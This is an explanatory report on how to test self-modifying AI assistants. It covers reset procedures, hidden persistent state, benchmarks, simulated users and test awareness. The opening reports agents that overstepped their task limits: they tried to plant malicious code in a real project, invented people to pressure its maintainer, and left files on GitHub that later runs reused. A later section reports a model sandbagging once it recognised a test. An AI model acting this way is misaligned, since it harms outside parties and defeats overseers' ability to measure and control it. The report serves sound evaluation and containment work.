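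In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and ended every run within an hour.

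Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and files on GitHub with instructions for using them, and agents in later runs found and used them. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agents understood they were acting on the real world.

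The leftovers on GitHub would be a serious problem for a study of self-modification. Such a study might compare an assistant that keeps its notes with one whose notes the tester wipes before each task. If the first assistant has posted its notes on a public website, the second can find them there even after the tester wipes the sandbox.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes, which it had made by October 1, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

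- Internet access. Staff must now justify giving agents access instead of granting it by default, and finer controls limit what the agents can reach.
- Real-time monitoring. In July, general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact. AISI committed to monitors that watch each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block an action that goes beyond the task.
- Evaluation design. Designers should assume that a capable model may overstep, and limit in advance how far it can go. AISI also committed to extra checks that each task is solvable by the intended route.

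AISI calls this the first phase of continuing work, and it has resumed most but not all of its evaluations. In August it also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and that it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

### How much internet access does a test need?

Sometimes a tester gives an agent internet access by mistake. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from another company's test environment. In a similar case at OpenAI, the testers had told the model that it had no internet access when it did. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked that website. A simple check for internet access from inside the sandbox before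 each trial might have prevented this, but stronger virtual machines would not have. The commentary also argues that evaluators should record the configuration of every run. Such records are especially useful when the assistant can change its own configuration halfway through a study.

Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A tester comparing two versions of an assistant would have to count those interrupted trials as results. If the self-modifying version triggers the classifier more often, leaving out its interrupted trials would make it look better than it is.

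OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web, but this setup still needs some outside connections for tasks such as logging and authentication. OpenAI's attacking agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that provided these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. An "offline" testbed therefore needs repeated testing too.

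Simulation can replace much live access, but a simulation can take months to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no human defenders. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used the test. AISI still learned something from it, because it saw the models carry out original security research for the first time. Simulations can also reproduce the kind of misconduct that AISI first saw on the live internet. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

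The case for open internet access is weaker for an office assistant than for an agent that tries to break into networks. A tester can put the owner's preferences, the filing rules and the awkward suppliers into mock services, where a mistake harms nobody. If a task depends on an outside website, the tester can allow that one address and block the rest. Some risk remains, and the website may change between trials, so that the assistant with the new filing rule and the assistant without it no longer face the same task.

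## What is reset between trials, and what is kept?

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the usual rule for testing agents, which is to wipe the environment before every trial and refill it with the same starting data. Since this would also erase a self-modifying assistant's changes, the tester should restore the whole world state and carry over only the part of the persistent state under study. In the invoice example, the tester returns the mailbox and folders to a known condition, keeps the new line in AGENTS.md, and erases everything else the assistant picked up during the first batch.

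### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the tester wants to know whether the filing rule helps with a second batch of invoices.

1. Build the image. Fix the versions of the operating system, the harness and the mock services.
2. Seed the world. Load the mailbox with the first batch and create the folders.
3. Record checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a changed file almost certainly gives a different code.
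4. Run the first task.
5. Stop the process. Let the assistant's background work finish first, or cancel it and confirm that it has stopped.
6. Export the declared state. Copy out only what the tester listed in advance, in this case AGENTS.md, and record its checksum.
7. Start a fresh container and a new process from the same image, and seed them with the second batch.
8. Import the declared state.
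9. Check for differences. Compare the new container with a clean one prepared for the second batch. AGENTS.md should be the only file that differs.
10. Run the second task and score it.

The comparison copy goes through steps 7 to 10 with the original AGENTS.md.

The tester could instead copy the whole container and delete what doesn't belong, but anything the tester forgot to delete would carry over unnoticed. A short export list can leave out something the assistant needs. If the assistant wrote a skill that relies on a program it installed elsewhere, exporting only the skill would break it. *Returning to Development States* (2026), a paper on coding agents, points out that progress can be stored in a database, an installed package or a running service, where a copy of the text and code would miss it. In such cases the tester may need a snapshot of the whole machine.

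### A harness that does this for OpenClaw

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness close to this procedure, built to study the security of OpenClaw's memory. The harness runs OpenClaw in Harbor containers. Before each task, it seeds a workspace and marks OpenClaw's first-run setup as complete. Local services stand in for email, chat, a forum and an online marketplace.

Each trial has two tasks. When the first ends, the verifier archives the workspace. The harness then runs the second as a separate job, which starts with the archived Markdown files in a fresh container, with a new OpenClaw process and no conversation history. The verifier scores each task from the service logs, the model's replies and the workspace. The assistant cannot change the verifier or its results.

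The first session can therefore affect the second only through those text files, so any improvement cannot come from the running conversation.

But the text files don't include what OpenClaw stores outside the workspace, such as its settings and session transcripts. Ma and colleagues were studying AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md and TOOLS.md, so it made sense to leave out the rest. A tester interested in everything OpenClaw learns would need to export more. Otherwise, an assistant that lost its new skills during the transfer could appear to have learned nothing.

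### Where state hides

Some state is easy to miss because it isn't in a file that anyone thinks of as the assistant's or the world's.

- Caches. A cache is a stored copy that saves a program from repeating work. OpenClaw's memory index is separate from the notes it covers, so if the tester deletes a note but restores an old index, a search might still return the deleted text.
- Background jobs. A program that the assistant started may still be running when the next trial begins. OpenClaw's *Tests*, a guide for the project's own developers, includes a command that first kills any leftover copy of the assistant's main process.
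- Environment variables. These are settings that a program inherits from whatever starts it. One of them tells OpenClaw which folder to use as its workspace, so a leftover value could connect a supposedly fresh assistant to its old notes. Names can matter too. Microsoft (2026) warns that user names and folder names in a test environment can skew an agent's behaviour, so "invoices_with_rule" would be a bad name for a folder.
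- Version-control history. If the version-control program git is installed, OpenClaw sets it up automatically in every new workspace. Once someone has saved the filing rule to the history, deleting it from AGENTS.md doesn't remove it. Old history is what gave Claude an unfair advantage in Anthropic's internal tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, avoid the problem when they rebuild a coding agent's unfinished work: they apply its changes to the files without adding them to the history.
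- Server-side sessions. An outside service may keep logins, drafts or conversation threads on its own computers, where wiping the container has no effect. Each trial needs a new account or a new copy of the mock service.
- The clock. OpenClaw recommends that the assistant read today's and yesterday's logs when a session starts. If the second batch arrives two days after the first, the assistant may not read the log that contains the owner's correction. Both copies should start at the same simulated time.

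### Checking that the reset worked

A small experiment by Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, shows that the order of the steps matters. They replayed fixed tool calls, without a language model, on a local service that applied each change after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run A requested a change and ended. Run B then began with fresh task files but used the same service.

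A's change altered B's score in all 150 pairs with a delay, but in none of the 50 pairs without one, because there B's setup overwrote the change. The problem also disappeared when each run had its own storage, or when the harness waited for A's change to finish before restoring the service and checking it. Casheekar and Tangirala deliberately built in the delays and the shared service, so their figures do not measure how often this happens in real tests. Their results show that a tester who restores the world before the last operation has finished may have to restore it again.

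Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten test procedures. Eight specified what they reset or deliberately kept, but none gave a complete rule for unfinished operations, and six did not mention them although their environments made them possible. Only one reviewer read the documents, and teams may have safeguards they did not describe. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" that lists every operation or resource that might outlast a run, its status, and how it could reach another run. For a self-modifying assistant, the record should include any jobs the assistant has scheduled for itself. *AlphaDiana* (2026) takes a related approach by making reset part of the specification that every test environment must meet.

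A check that takes less work is to run an agent that does nothing. If the verifier finds eleven of the twenty new invoices correctly filed after an idle run, then either the reset failed or the task was partly complete from the start. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included an idle agent in its tests of agents that play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. The idle agent passed the first stage of two of the 12 main series of tasks, which have 10 and 13 stages. Both series begin with finding coal, and there is exposed coal near the starting point. No earlier trial had left the coal there, but an idle run would also reveal that kind of leftover.

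Testing with an idle assistant won't catch everything. An idle assistant would get no credit for empty folders named after suppliers, but an active one could copy the pattern. The file comparison in step 9 is needed to find such folders.

### Keeping the code and wiping the notes

A tester who can reset everything reliably still has to decide which parts of the persistent state to keep. *MemScope* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one agent does the tasks and another repairs the code that stores and retrieves the first agent's memories. Two kinds of state therefore persist in this system, the memory code and the memories.

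Su and colleagues planned five rounds of development on 30 tasks. For xBench, a set of web research questions, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the repaired code carried over from round to round. Memories built up within a round, but the team wiped them before the next so that notes from an earlier round could not make a later repair look good.

They then compared the original code with the final version, starting both with empty memories:

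| Test | Model | Original code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| xBench, 70 questions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 49 correct | 55 correct |
| xBench, 70 questions | Kimi K2.7 Code | 50 correct | 53 correct |
| ALFWorld, 67 unseen tasks | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34 completed | 48 completed |

Before the 67 ALFWorld tasks, both versions collected memories by working through the same series of other tasks. The xBench gains could easily be luck. With Kimi, for example, the new code corrected seven wrong answers but got four wrong that had been right. The ALFWorld gain is harder to dismiss as luck, although it comes from a single pass through the tasks.

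The team did not make this split in its results on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. When the memory system offered guidance, the agent answered 65.6% of questions correctly with the original code and 84.1% with the evolved code. But the stored memories also differed, so this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the code.

What to reset between trials depends on what the tester wants to learn. A developer deciding whether to release new memory code would want to test it with empty memories, because new users will start that way. An owner who wants to know whether six months of use has improved an assistant should keep both the code and the memories.

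### MC-EvoBench: does practice carry over to a new world?

MC-EvoBench (Song et al., October 2026) describes an agent as A = (π, z, U), where π chooses actions, z is everything the agent can retain, and U is the rule that updates z from experience. World state is separate and includes the agent's tools, materials and position, and any changes to the landscape. The distinction matters in Minecraft because an agent that still has its stone pickaxe can mine better without having learned anything.

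Each test has a practice phase and a target phase. After practice, the tester freezes z and records its checksum. The agent then enters a reset world with no possessions and keeps only one declared artifact, such as a memory file. It can read this memory during the target task but not add to it. The study therefore measures the effect of stored experience but not of continued updating, which Chen and colleagues' Evolving condition includes.

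The benchmark can handle skills, prompts or new model weights, but the transfer study tested only one agent, an extension of an earlier system called JARVIS-1. In this agent, a language model breaks the task into short instructions, and a separate controller that doesn't learn carries them out. The artifact is a text file of past attempts, each with a sentence of advice. When planning, the model receives up to four attempts whose instructions resemble the current one.

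There were three pairs of practice and target tasks. The agent practised collecting birch logs and making planks before doing the same with acacia, making a wooden axe before a wooden shovel, and making a stone pickaxe before a stone shovel. It attempted each target under four conditions:

| Condition | Practice | False conclusion it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | None | The agent succeeded, so practice must have helped |
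| Related | Tasks similar to the target | None (this is the condition under test) |
| Unrelated | Other collecting tasks, for the same number of game steps | The lessons were relevant, when any practice would have helped as much |
| Shuffled | The related tasks in reverse order, for the same number of game steps | The order of the lessons didn't matter, or mattered when it didn't |

The world reset guards against a further mistake, which is to credit learning for what a leftover tool did.

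Song and colleagues repeated every condition with five seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices. On average, the agent passed this share of the target's stages:

| Target | Stages | No prior | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia planks | 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden shovel | 5 | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone shovel | 8 | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

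Related practice did not raise the average for any target, and the agent did worse on both shovels after it. Song and colleagues report finding no stable transfer, but the results are also too noisy to show that practice did harm. For the acacia planks, related practice scored five percentage points above the average of the unrelated and shuffled conditions, with a 95% interval from −72 to +82. A team that ran only the second seed would have seen related practice raise the score from 50% to 100%, while a team that ran only the fourth would have seen the score fall from 100% to zero.

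The agent's lack of basic skill also limits what the study can show. In separate tests without practice, JARVIS-1 with a GPT planner scored no better than the idle agent. None of the three strongest configurations made a crafting table in those tests, and both shovel tasks require one. The agent could barely collect wood, so it had little chance to use a lesson about shovels. Every transfer run also used the same world seed, so the five seeds varied only the agent's choices.

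The shuffled condition is a weak control for task order. It reversed the order, so the agent started by trying to make the final item with no materials. An episode ends when the agent fails a stage, and all 75 shuffled practice episodes ended at the time limit on the first stage, so the agent never reached the other tasks. If related practice had beaten shuffled practice, the advantage might have come from having some successes to remember rather than from meeting the tasks in a sensible order.

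The amount of computing also differed, even though the number of game steps was equal. Before the stone shovel, the agent called its planning model about 25 times in related practice and 16 times in each of the other two conditions. If related practice had helped, the extra planning could also have explained the improvement.

These problems make it hard to draw conclusions about memory in general. The study is still a useful model for separating the effects of practice from those of possessions, and its published scores for each seed let readers easily see how little can be concluded from the averages.

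### When a full reset is wrong

An assistant in real use usually returns to unfinished work, such as half-filed invoices, a supplier waiting for an answer and folders that somebody else arranged badly. A test that restores a tidy environment before every trial therefore gives little evidence of how the assistant will cope in real use.

*SWE-Residual* measures this for coding agents that did not modify themselves. Li and colleagues collected 198 cases in which an agent had submitted its work as complete but hidden tests still failed. They gave five other agents the original request and the unfinished work, without saying that anything was wrong. On DeepSWE, a set of software repair tasks, the agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started the same tasks from scratch, and their ranking changed. In most of the failed DeepSWE runs, exactly the same tests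 were failing at the end as at the start.

Those figures suggest that a clean-start score can be a poor guide to which assistant will do best in an office where earlier work was left unfinished. They don't show how much inherited work hurts performance on average, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose work that looked finished and wasn't. A self-modifying assistant will often inherit its own mistakes, perhaps along with a note in its memory recording that the job is done.

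Resetting memory and world separately can also make them contradict each other. Suppose the assistant's notes say it promised a supplier a reply by Friday, but the tester has restored a mailbox from before the supplier wrote. The assistant may waste time looking for the message or decide that its notes are unreliable. The tester can avoid this by setting up a world that agrees with the notes and giving the same world to both copies.

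Sometimes a full reset isn't practical. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to use Android phones. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so between tasks they only return it to the home screen, and files and the clipboard may carry over. They treat this as useful practice for the real world, where resetting a phone doesn't undo a social media post. They still fully reset the phones from time to time, because leftovers from earlier tasks could make some later ones trivial.

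They also propose that the agent prepare for each task and clean up afterwards. That may be good training, but it would be a poor way to compare two versions of an assistant. The version that cleaned up better would start its next task in a tidier environment, and the tester could mistake that advantage for greater skill at the task itself.

For a personal assistant, the best compromise is probably to restore everything at the start of each lineage (one complete run of self-modification) and then let files and obligations accumulate until the run ends. Tasks are then no longer cleanly separated. As Casheekar and Tangirala point out, the unit of analysis becomes the whole stream of connected tasks, so a month of invoices handled by one assistant counts as one result.

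## How are realistic tasks and settings built?

A month of simulated invoices is a useful test only if it resembles a month in a real office. The requests can be ones that real owners make, the mailbox and accounting software can behave like real products, and, as in a real work history, tasks can depend on earlier ones and facts can change over the month.

Each kind of realism makes a test harder to repeat. Real requests refer to private files that other testers don't have, real software changes without notice, and in a realistic history, later tasks depend on what the assistant did months earlier. Most benchmarks achieve one kind of realism and give up some of the others.

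### Requests from real sessions

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 281 tasks made from the logs of an organisation whose employees use OpenClaw at work. The logs held 76,155 sessions in which the assistant used tools. Removing noise and repeated attempts left 40,713. Of these, 6,995 passed a quality screen, and 5,260 had an outcome that a program could check. The team reduced these to 414 candidates and kept 281 after a final review.

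For each task, they rebuilt the files the employee had been working on, rewrote the request so it made sense on its own, and wrote a verifier. They rejected requests that needed a private service they couldn't imitate, and ones where success was a matter of taste.

So much filtering could have skewed the mix of tasks, so Lv and colleagues compared the final set with the original sessions on task type, number of user messages, number of available tools and number of tool calls. They measured each difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The largest value was 0.045. Of the benchmarks they examined, *RealClawBench* was also the closest to 11,638 later sessions that had supplied none of its tasks.

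The filtering therefore preserved the mix of task types, at least for this one organisation. But tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the filtering tends to remove or simplify tasks that involve credentials, private services or unstable outside resources. A personal assistant's work often involves all three.

Rewriting the requests makes the tasks repeatable, but it also removes the kind of request where the assistant's own notes would help most. An employee might ask the assistant to "file these like last time", but a tester who doesn't know what was done last time has to spell out the instruction. Each task starts in a clean workspace, so the benchmark has realistic requests but no history. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 65.8% of the tasks on average over three runs.

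Few testers have access to logs like these. The benchmark *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) instead bases its mix of workplace tasks on public signs of demand. The paper describes freezing each release so that everyone faces the same tasks until a newer release replaces it.

### Software that behaves like the real thing

Builders of mock services tend to choose tasks that are easy to imitate and check, which Long, Du and colleagues (2026) call "mockability bias" in *LiveClawBench*. They tried to avoid it by first listing what makes an assistant's work difficult and then building the software those difficulties required. The current version of the benchmark has 22 mock services and 134 cases, 12 of them about safety. Unlike ClawsBench, which imitates the requests that programs send to each service, LiveClawBench also has web pages for the assistant to navigate.

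The cases come partly from patterns in how people use OpenClaw and partly from older benchmarks. For example, the team could take an airline-booking task and add evidence in an email and a conflicting calendar entry. They labelled each case with up to six complexity factors. Four of them, with invented invoice examples, lowered the average score as follows:

| Factor | Example | Drop in score, in points |
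|---|---|---|
| Services depend on each other | The invoice is in the mailbox but the order is in the accounts | 11.6 |
| The goal is partly unstated | The owner says "sort out the supplier problem" | 17.4 |
| Something changes during the task | The supplier sends a corrected invoice halfway through | 17.0 |
| The assistant must recheck the result after a change | The earlier payment no longer matches the invoice | 20.6 |

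The other two factors are a starting state that contains errors and stored knowledge that the assistant has to keep up to date.

These drops compare cases with a factor to different cases with none, so other differences between the cases could explain part of each drop. The last two drops also rest on relatively few cases. Running the same invoice task with and without the corrected invoice would give stronger evidence. The labels are still useful. For the five best models, the factors accounted for 18.6% of the variation in scores between cases and the domain for 9.6%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

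To make the cases repeatable, Long and colleagues package each one in a fixed container image and set its dates relative to the day of the run, so a meeting scheduled for "tomorrow" always falls on the following day. A language model judges the open-ended tasks, which makes the scoring less repeatable. The assistants' behaviour also varies between attempts. Kimi-K2.7-Code, which had the highest average score (76.0 out of 100), passed 70.9% of cases at least once in three attempts, but only 51.5% all three times.

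### Histories in which facts change

An assistant that keeps notes will eventually have outdated ones. To test this, someone has to write a history in which the facts change at known times.

*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 12 such histories. Each has a hidden record of what really happened, but the assistant sees only several hundred messages from channels such as Slack and email, and a handful of documents, which are incomplete and sometimes conflict. In one example, a message describes a four-minute outage but the monitoring log shows 47 minutes. Across the 12 histories, the assistant goes through 337 rounds of questions and checks, and new messages or files arrive at 45 points. Every history includes at least one update that makes an earlier correct answer wrong. Each also contains sources that agree, so an assistant can't score well by treating everything as disputed.

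The histories also test whether the assistant learns the owner's preferences. The owner first hints at a preference, such as by asking for a table, and then corrects the assistant's output. Later rounds score the assistant on whether it follows the preference without a reminder.

GPT-5.5 did best in OpenClaw, with 78.3% of rounds correct. The number of updates mattered less than the kind of update. Assistants did well when new evidence added to earlier evidence, and worse when it required them to reinterpret earlier evidence. This finding comes from a small set of case studies, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

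Ji and colleagues also tested MetaClaw, a self-modifying framework that adds skills to OpenClaw. Across four models, it raised accuracy by between zero and 0.6 percentage points, or at most about two rounds in 337. They conclude that MetaClaw mainly makes assistants more consistent, but differences this small could easily disappear if the test were repeated.

The updates in *ClawArena* arrive at fixed rounds, regardless of what the assistant has done. Two versions of an assistant therefore receive the same updates at the same time, but neither faces the consequences of its mistakes. *FutureSim* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with real events. Agents make forecasts while the simulation releases news articles in date order, and the sandbox hides everything published after the simulated day.

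### Old experience in a changed world

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ReScopeBench, a benchmark in which consequences accumulate from one task to the next. It has 18 simulated applications and 352 tasks, arranged in streams of 16, 24 or 32. In the cinema application, for example, the agent books seats for customers. Just before the ninth task, new showings replace some of the old ones. Before the seventeenth, the rules about which sales channels the cinema accepts change. Nobody tells the agent about either change. The benchmark has 26 such changes, and each leaves some of the agent's earlier knowledge valid.

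The agents also have limited resources for looking things up and acting. Without a limit, an agent could rediscover everything for each task and never need its notes. Huang and colleagues set the limits high enough for an agent to finish the work and investigate a change, but too low for an exhaustive search.

They ran 20 models in the Hermes harness under two conditions. In one, the agent kept its memory, its skills and a searchable history of earlier tasks. In the other, the testers cleared all of these between tasks. Every task began with a new conversation, but the simulated application carried on from where the agent had left it. Some of the results, out of 100, were:

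| Model | Task score, experience cleared | Task score, experience kept | Score on first task after a change, experience kept | Changed facts correctly saved after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 |

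All 20 models scored higher when they kept their experience. The size of the gain depends heavily on the budgets, though, which were meant to make rediscovery difficult. An office assistant that can search the whole mailbox for a few cents would gain less. The gain also can't be credited entirely to what the agents chose to write down, because the first condition includes a history of earlier tasks. Each model completed only one stream per condition in each application, and the two copies of the application could diverge during the stream.

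Agents were better at keeping valid knowledge than at replacing outdated knowledge. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent had correctly recorded a set of facts before some of them changed. The agents' notes contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. Throughout, the notes retained about 90% of the facts that were still true.

Results from the file-storage application suggest that much of the delay in updating notes came before the agents had seen the changes, rather than from a failure to edit the notes. The team tracked 122 changed facts in this application. After the first affected task, the agents had not yet looked up the new version of 101 of them. By the fourth task, they had looked up 118, and they had saved 104 of those correctly by the end of the task in which they first saw them. Saved corrections didn't always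 last, and 14 had gone missing or become contradictory by the fourth task.

### Simulated users

Unlike this work, many office tasks need a user who answers questions in real time. A fixed script can't respond to an unexpected question, so testers often have a language model play the user. The model receives a goal and some private facts and writes the user's side of the conversation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models playing the user were easier to serve than people.

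Judging from the transcripts, this may be because people often write very short messages and leave out details, while simulated users tend to be polite and give all the information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. When unhappy, people were more likely to complain, while some simulated users more often tried another approach.

Measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people from four countries for 18 of the tasks. On tasks that the agent had completed in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded with 39% of American participants. On tasks that it had failed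 in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 31% of them. Some of the improvement on the failed tasks is to be expected, because a task chosen for five straight failures will often go better on the next attempt. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain that way.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%), for whom the simulation predicted its results less accurately, than with speakers of Standard American English (51%). An average over simulated customers would not show these differences.

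Neither study involved an assistant that modifies itself, which also learns from its user. If a simulated owner volunteered every detail, the assistant's notes would add little, and self-modification would look less useful than it is with real owners. The same might happen if the owner never pointed out mistakes, such as invoices in the wrong folder, because the assistant would have nothing to learn from.

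Better instructions may not be enough to fix the simulator. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, and its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and checking that the agents still rank in the same order. For a self-modifying assistant, the tester should also check that the changes still help when people replace the simulator.

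### Can the assistant tell that it is in a test?

A realistic setting can still give itself away. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment with OpenClaw, the researchers told the agent to find out what it could about how and why they had deployed it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, besides identifying the organisation running the test, it correctly inferred four kinds of facts:

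- the full name of an employee
- the cloud provider and hardware
- part of the internal system that connected it to language models
- a timeline of some of the organisation's research

The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was being evaluated. Because AISI had asked the agent to investigate, the experiment shows what such an agent can discover but provides little evidence about how often one would investigate unprompted during a routine task such as filing invoices.

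Agents sometimes notice, unprompted, that they are in an experiment. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated island world, describes early runs without a sandbox in which agents inferred this from the surrounding folders and began writing notes about what the experiment was testing. The researchers added a sandbox in response. In a self-modifying assistant, such notes would be part of the persistent state, so a suspicion formed in one session could affect every later session.

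*EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is assessing it, or badly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. An assistant that decides the suppliers are fictional might not check the amounts. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's model Muse Spark did this in a test by the safety group Apollo Research, after naming Apollo in its reasoning. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Most of this evidence concerns safety tests, and it is less clear how much suspicion affects routine office work.

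One response is to hide the test better. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making test environments more like real deployments as one of the main remedies. An assistant has no reason to act differently if nothing suggests it is being tested, so the tester doesn't have to guess how suspicion affected the score. A mailbox full of ordinary clutter also makes the work more realistic.

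But hiding the test from the assistant is difficult, and confirming that it is hidden is harder. AISI warns that removing every identifying detail may not help, because an empty environment is itself a clue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the openly available models it examined internally distinguish tests from real use. An assistant that keeps notes can also collect clues over months.

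Testers can instead accept that the assistant may notice it is being tested, and measure how much that changes its behaviour. Counting how often it mentions a test is unlikely to be enough. In *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent researcher analysed about 32,000 runs of six models and found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than what the models wrote in their reasoning. Those results are correlational, but they suggest that testers should vary the setting and watch what the assistant does. In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo and colleagues (2026) also recommend varying test conditions, as well as reassessing agents after deployment.

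For the invoice assistant, the tester could run the copies with and without the filing rule in two settings, one bare and one resembling a real office. Suppose the rule raises the number of correctly filed invoices from 11 to 17 in the realistic setting, but only from 15 to 17 in the bare one. The rule's benefit would then depend on the setting. This might be because the assistant suspects it is being tested, or because a cluttered mailbox is harder to search. To distinguish these explanations, the tester should change the clues that suggest a test but keep the task the same, for example by replacing realistic company names with obviously invented ones.

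If suspicion shifts both copies' scores by the same amount, the comparison between them still holds. The greater danger is that one copy is more suspicious than the other, for instance because only that copy has saved a note that the suppliers look fake. Making the office convincing is worthwhile either way, but the tester should also check the saved notes for such remarks before attributing the result to the filing rule.

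## Did the self-modification cause the difference?

Several things besides the new rule could explain why the invoice assistant went from eleven correct invoices to seventeen, so its score on the first batch is the wrong baseline for judging the rule. Xue and colleagues record how personal assistants perform when they first attempt a kind of task, but only to see how much they could improve.

### Ruling out the other explanations

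Each rival explanation calls for its own comparison:

| Other explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The later tasks were easier | The unchanged assistant does the same later tasks |
| Feedback and retries fixed the mistakes | Both copies get the same number of attempts |
| Files left over from earlier work helped | Both copies keep the files, but only one keeps the lesson |
| The assistant used more computing | The unchanged copy gets the same amount |
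| Any extra text would have helped | The unchanged copy gets irrelevant text of the same length |
| The assistant remembered an answer | The later tasks need the same method but have different answers |

The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) suggests two more baselines for assistants that keep notes. One copy of the assistant receives the complete record of its earlier work, and another can search a fixed collection of documents. If either does as well as the assistant with its own notes, choosing what to write down gave no advantage.

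A study can mistake the effect of retries for improvement. In *EvoLink-Bench*, Chen and colleagues allow up to three submissions per task, with feedback after each failure. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, assistants passed 59.7% of tasks on the first submission and another 6.7% on the second or third. A study that scored the old assistant on its first try and the new one on its last could therefore find a gain of nearly seven percentage points even if the new assistant were no better.

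A tester can also give the unchanged assistant many independent attempts. *CyberEvolver* (2026) tested agents that rewrite their own harness while attempting hacking challenges. It compared them with the original agent given 16 tries, which counted as solving a challenge if any try succeeded. The original agent's success rate had almost levelled off, rising by only 1.4% between the fourth try and the sixteenth. The self-modifying agent beat it by 13.6% while using 17.5% less text, so luck with repeated attempts is an unlikely explanation. However, *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robots, cites other work from the same year that attributed a substantial fraction of apparent self-evolution to luck.

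Counting the best of 16 attempts makes sense for hacking, where success is obvious. An office assistant's owner can't have each invoice filed 16 ways and keep the right one, so a single attempt with the same amount of compute is a fairer baseline.

To test whether extra text helps by itself, *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a short passage about a woman who cooks dumplings and a cat asleep on a sofa, in place of notes from stored experience. Three models' success rates were 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points lower than with no added text, but each difference was small enough to be chance. The passage and the real notes differed in length, so the test doesn't completely rule out an effect of length.

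Remembered answers are a particular problem when a test repeats identical tasks. *SEA-Eval* (2026) found cases in which OpenClaw finished a repeated task with very little text, apparently because it had memorised the steps. Xue and colleagues include control tasks for this and other shortcuts, and credit an assistant with learning only if its gain exceeds what the shortcuts could explain.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate three things an equal budget can mean. Giving both assistants the same budget for each task shows which one is better. Giving self-modification and its alternatives the same budget for making improvements shows whether self-modification is a good use of that budget. Counting all the resources used, including people's time and the resources used on failed changes, shows whether self-modification was worth doing at all.

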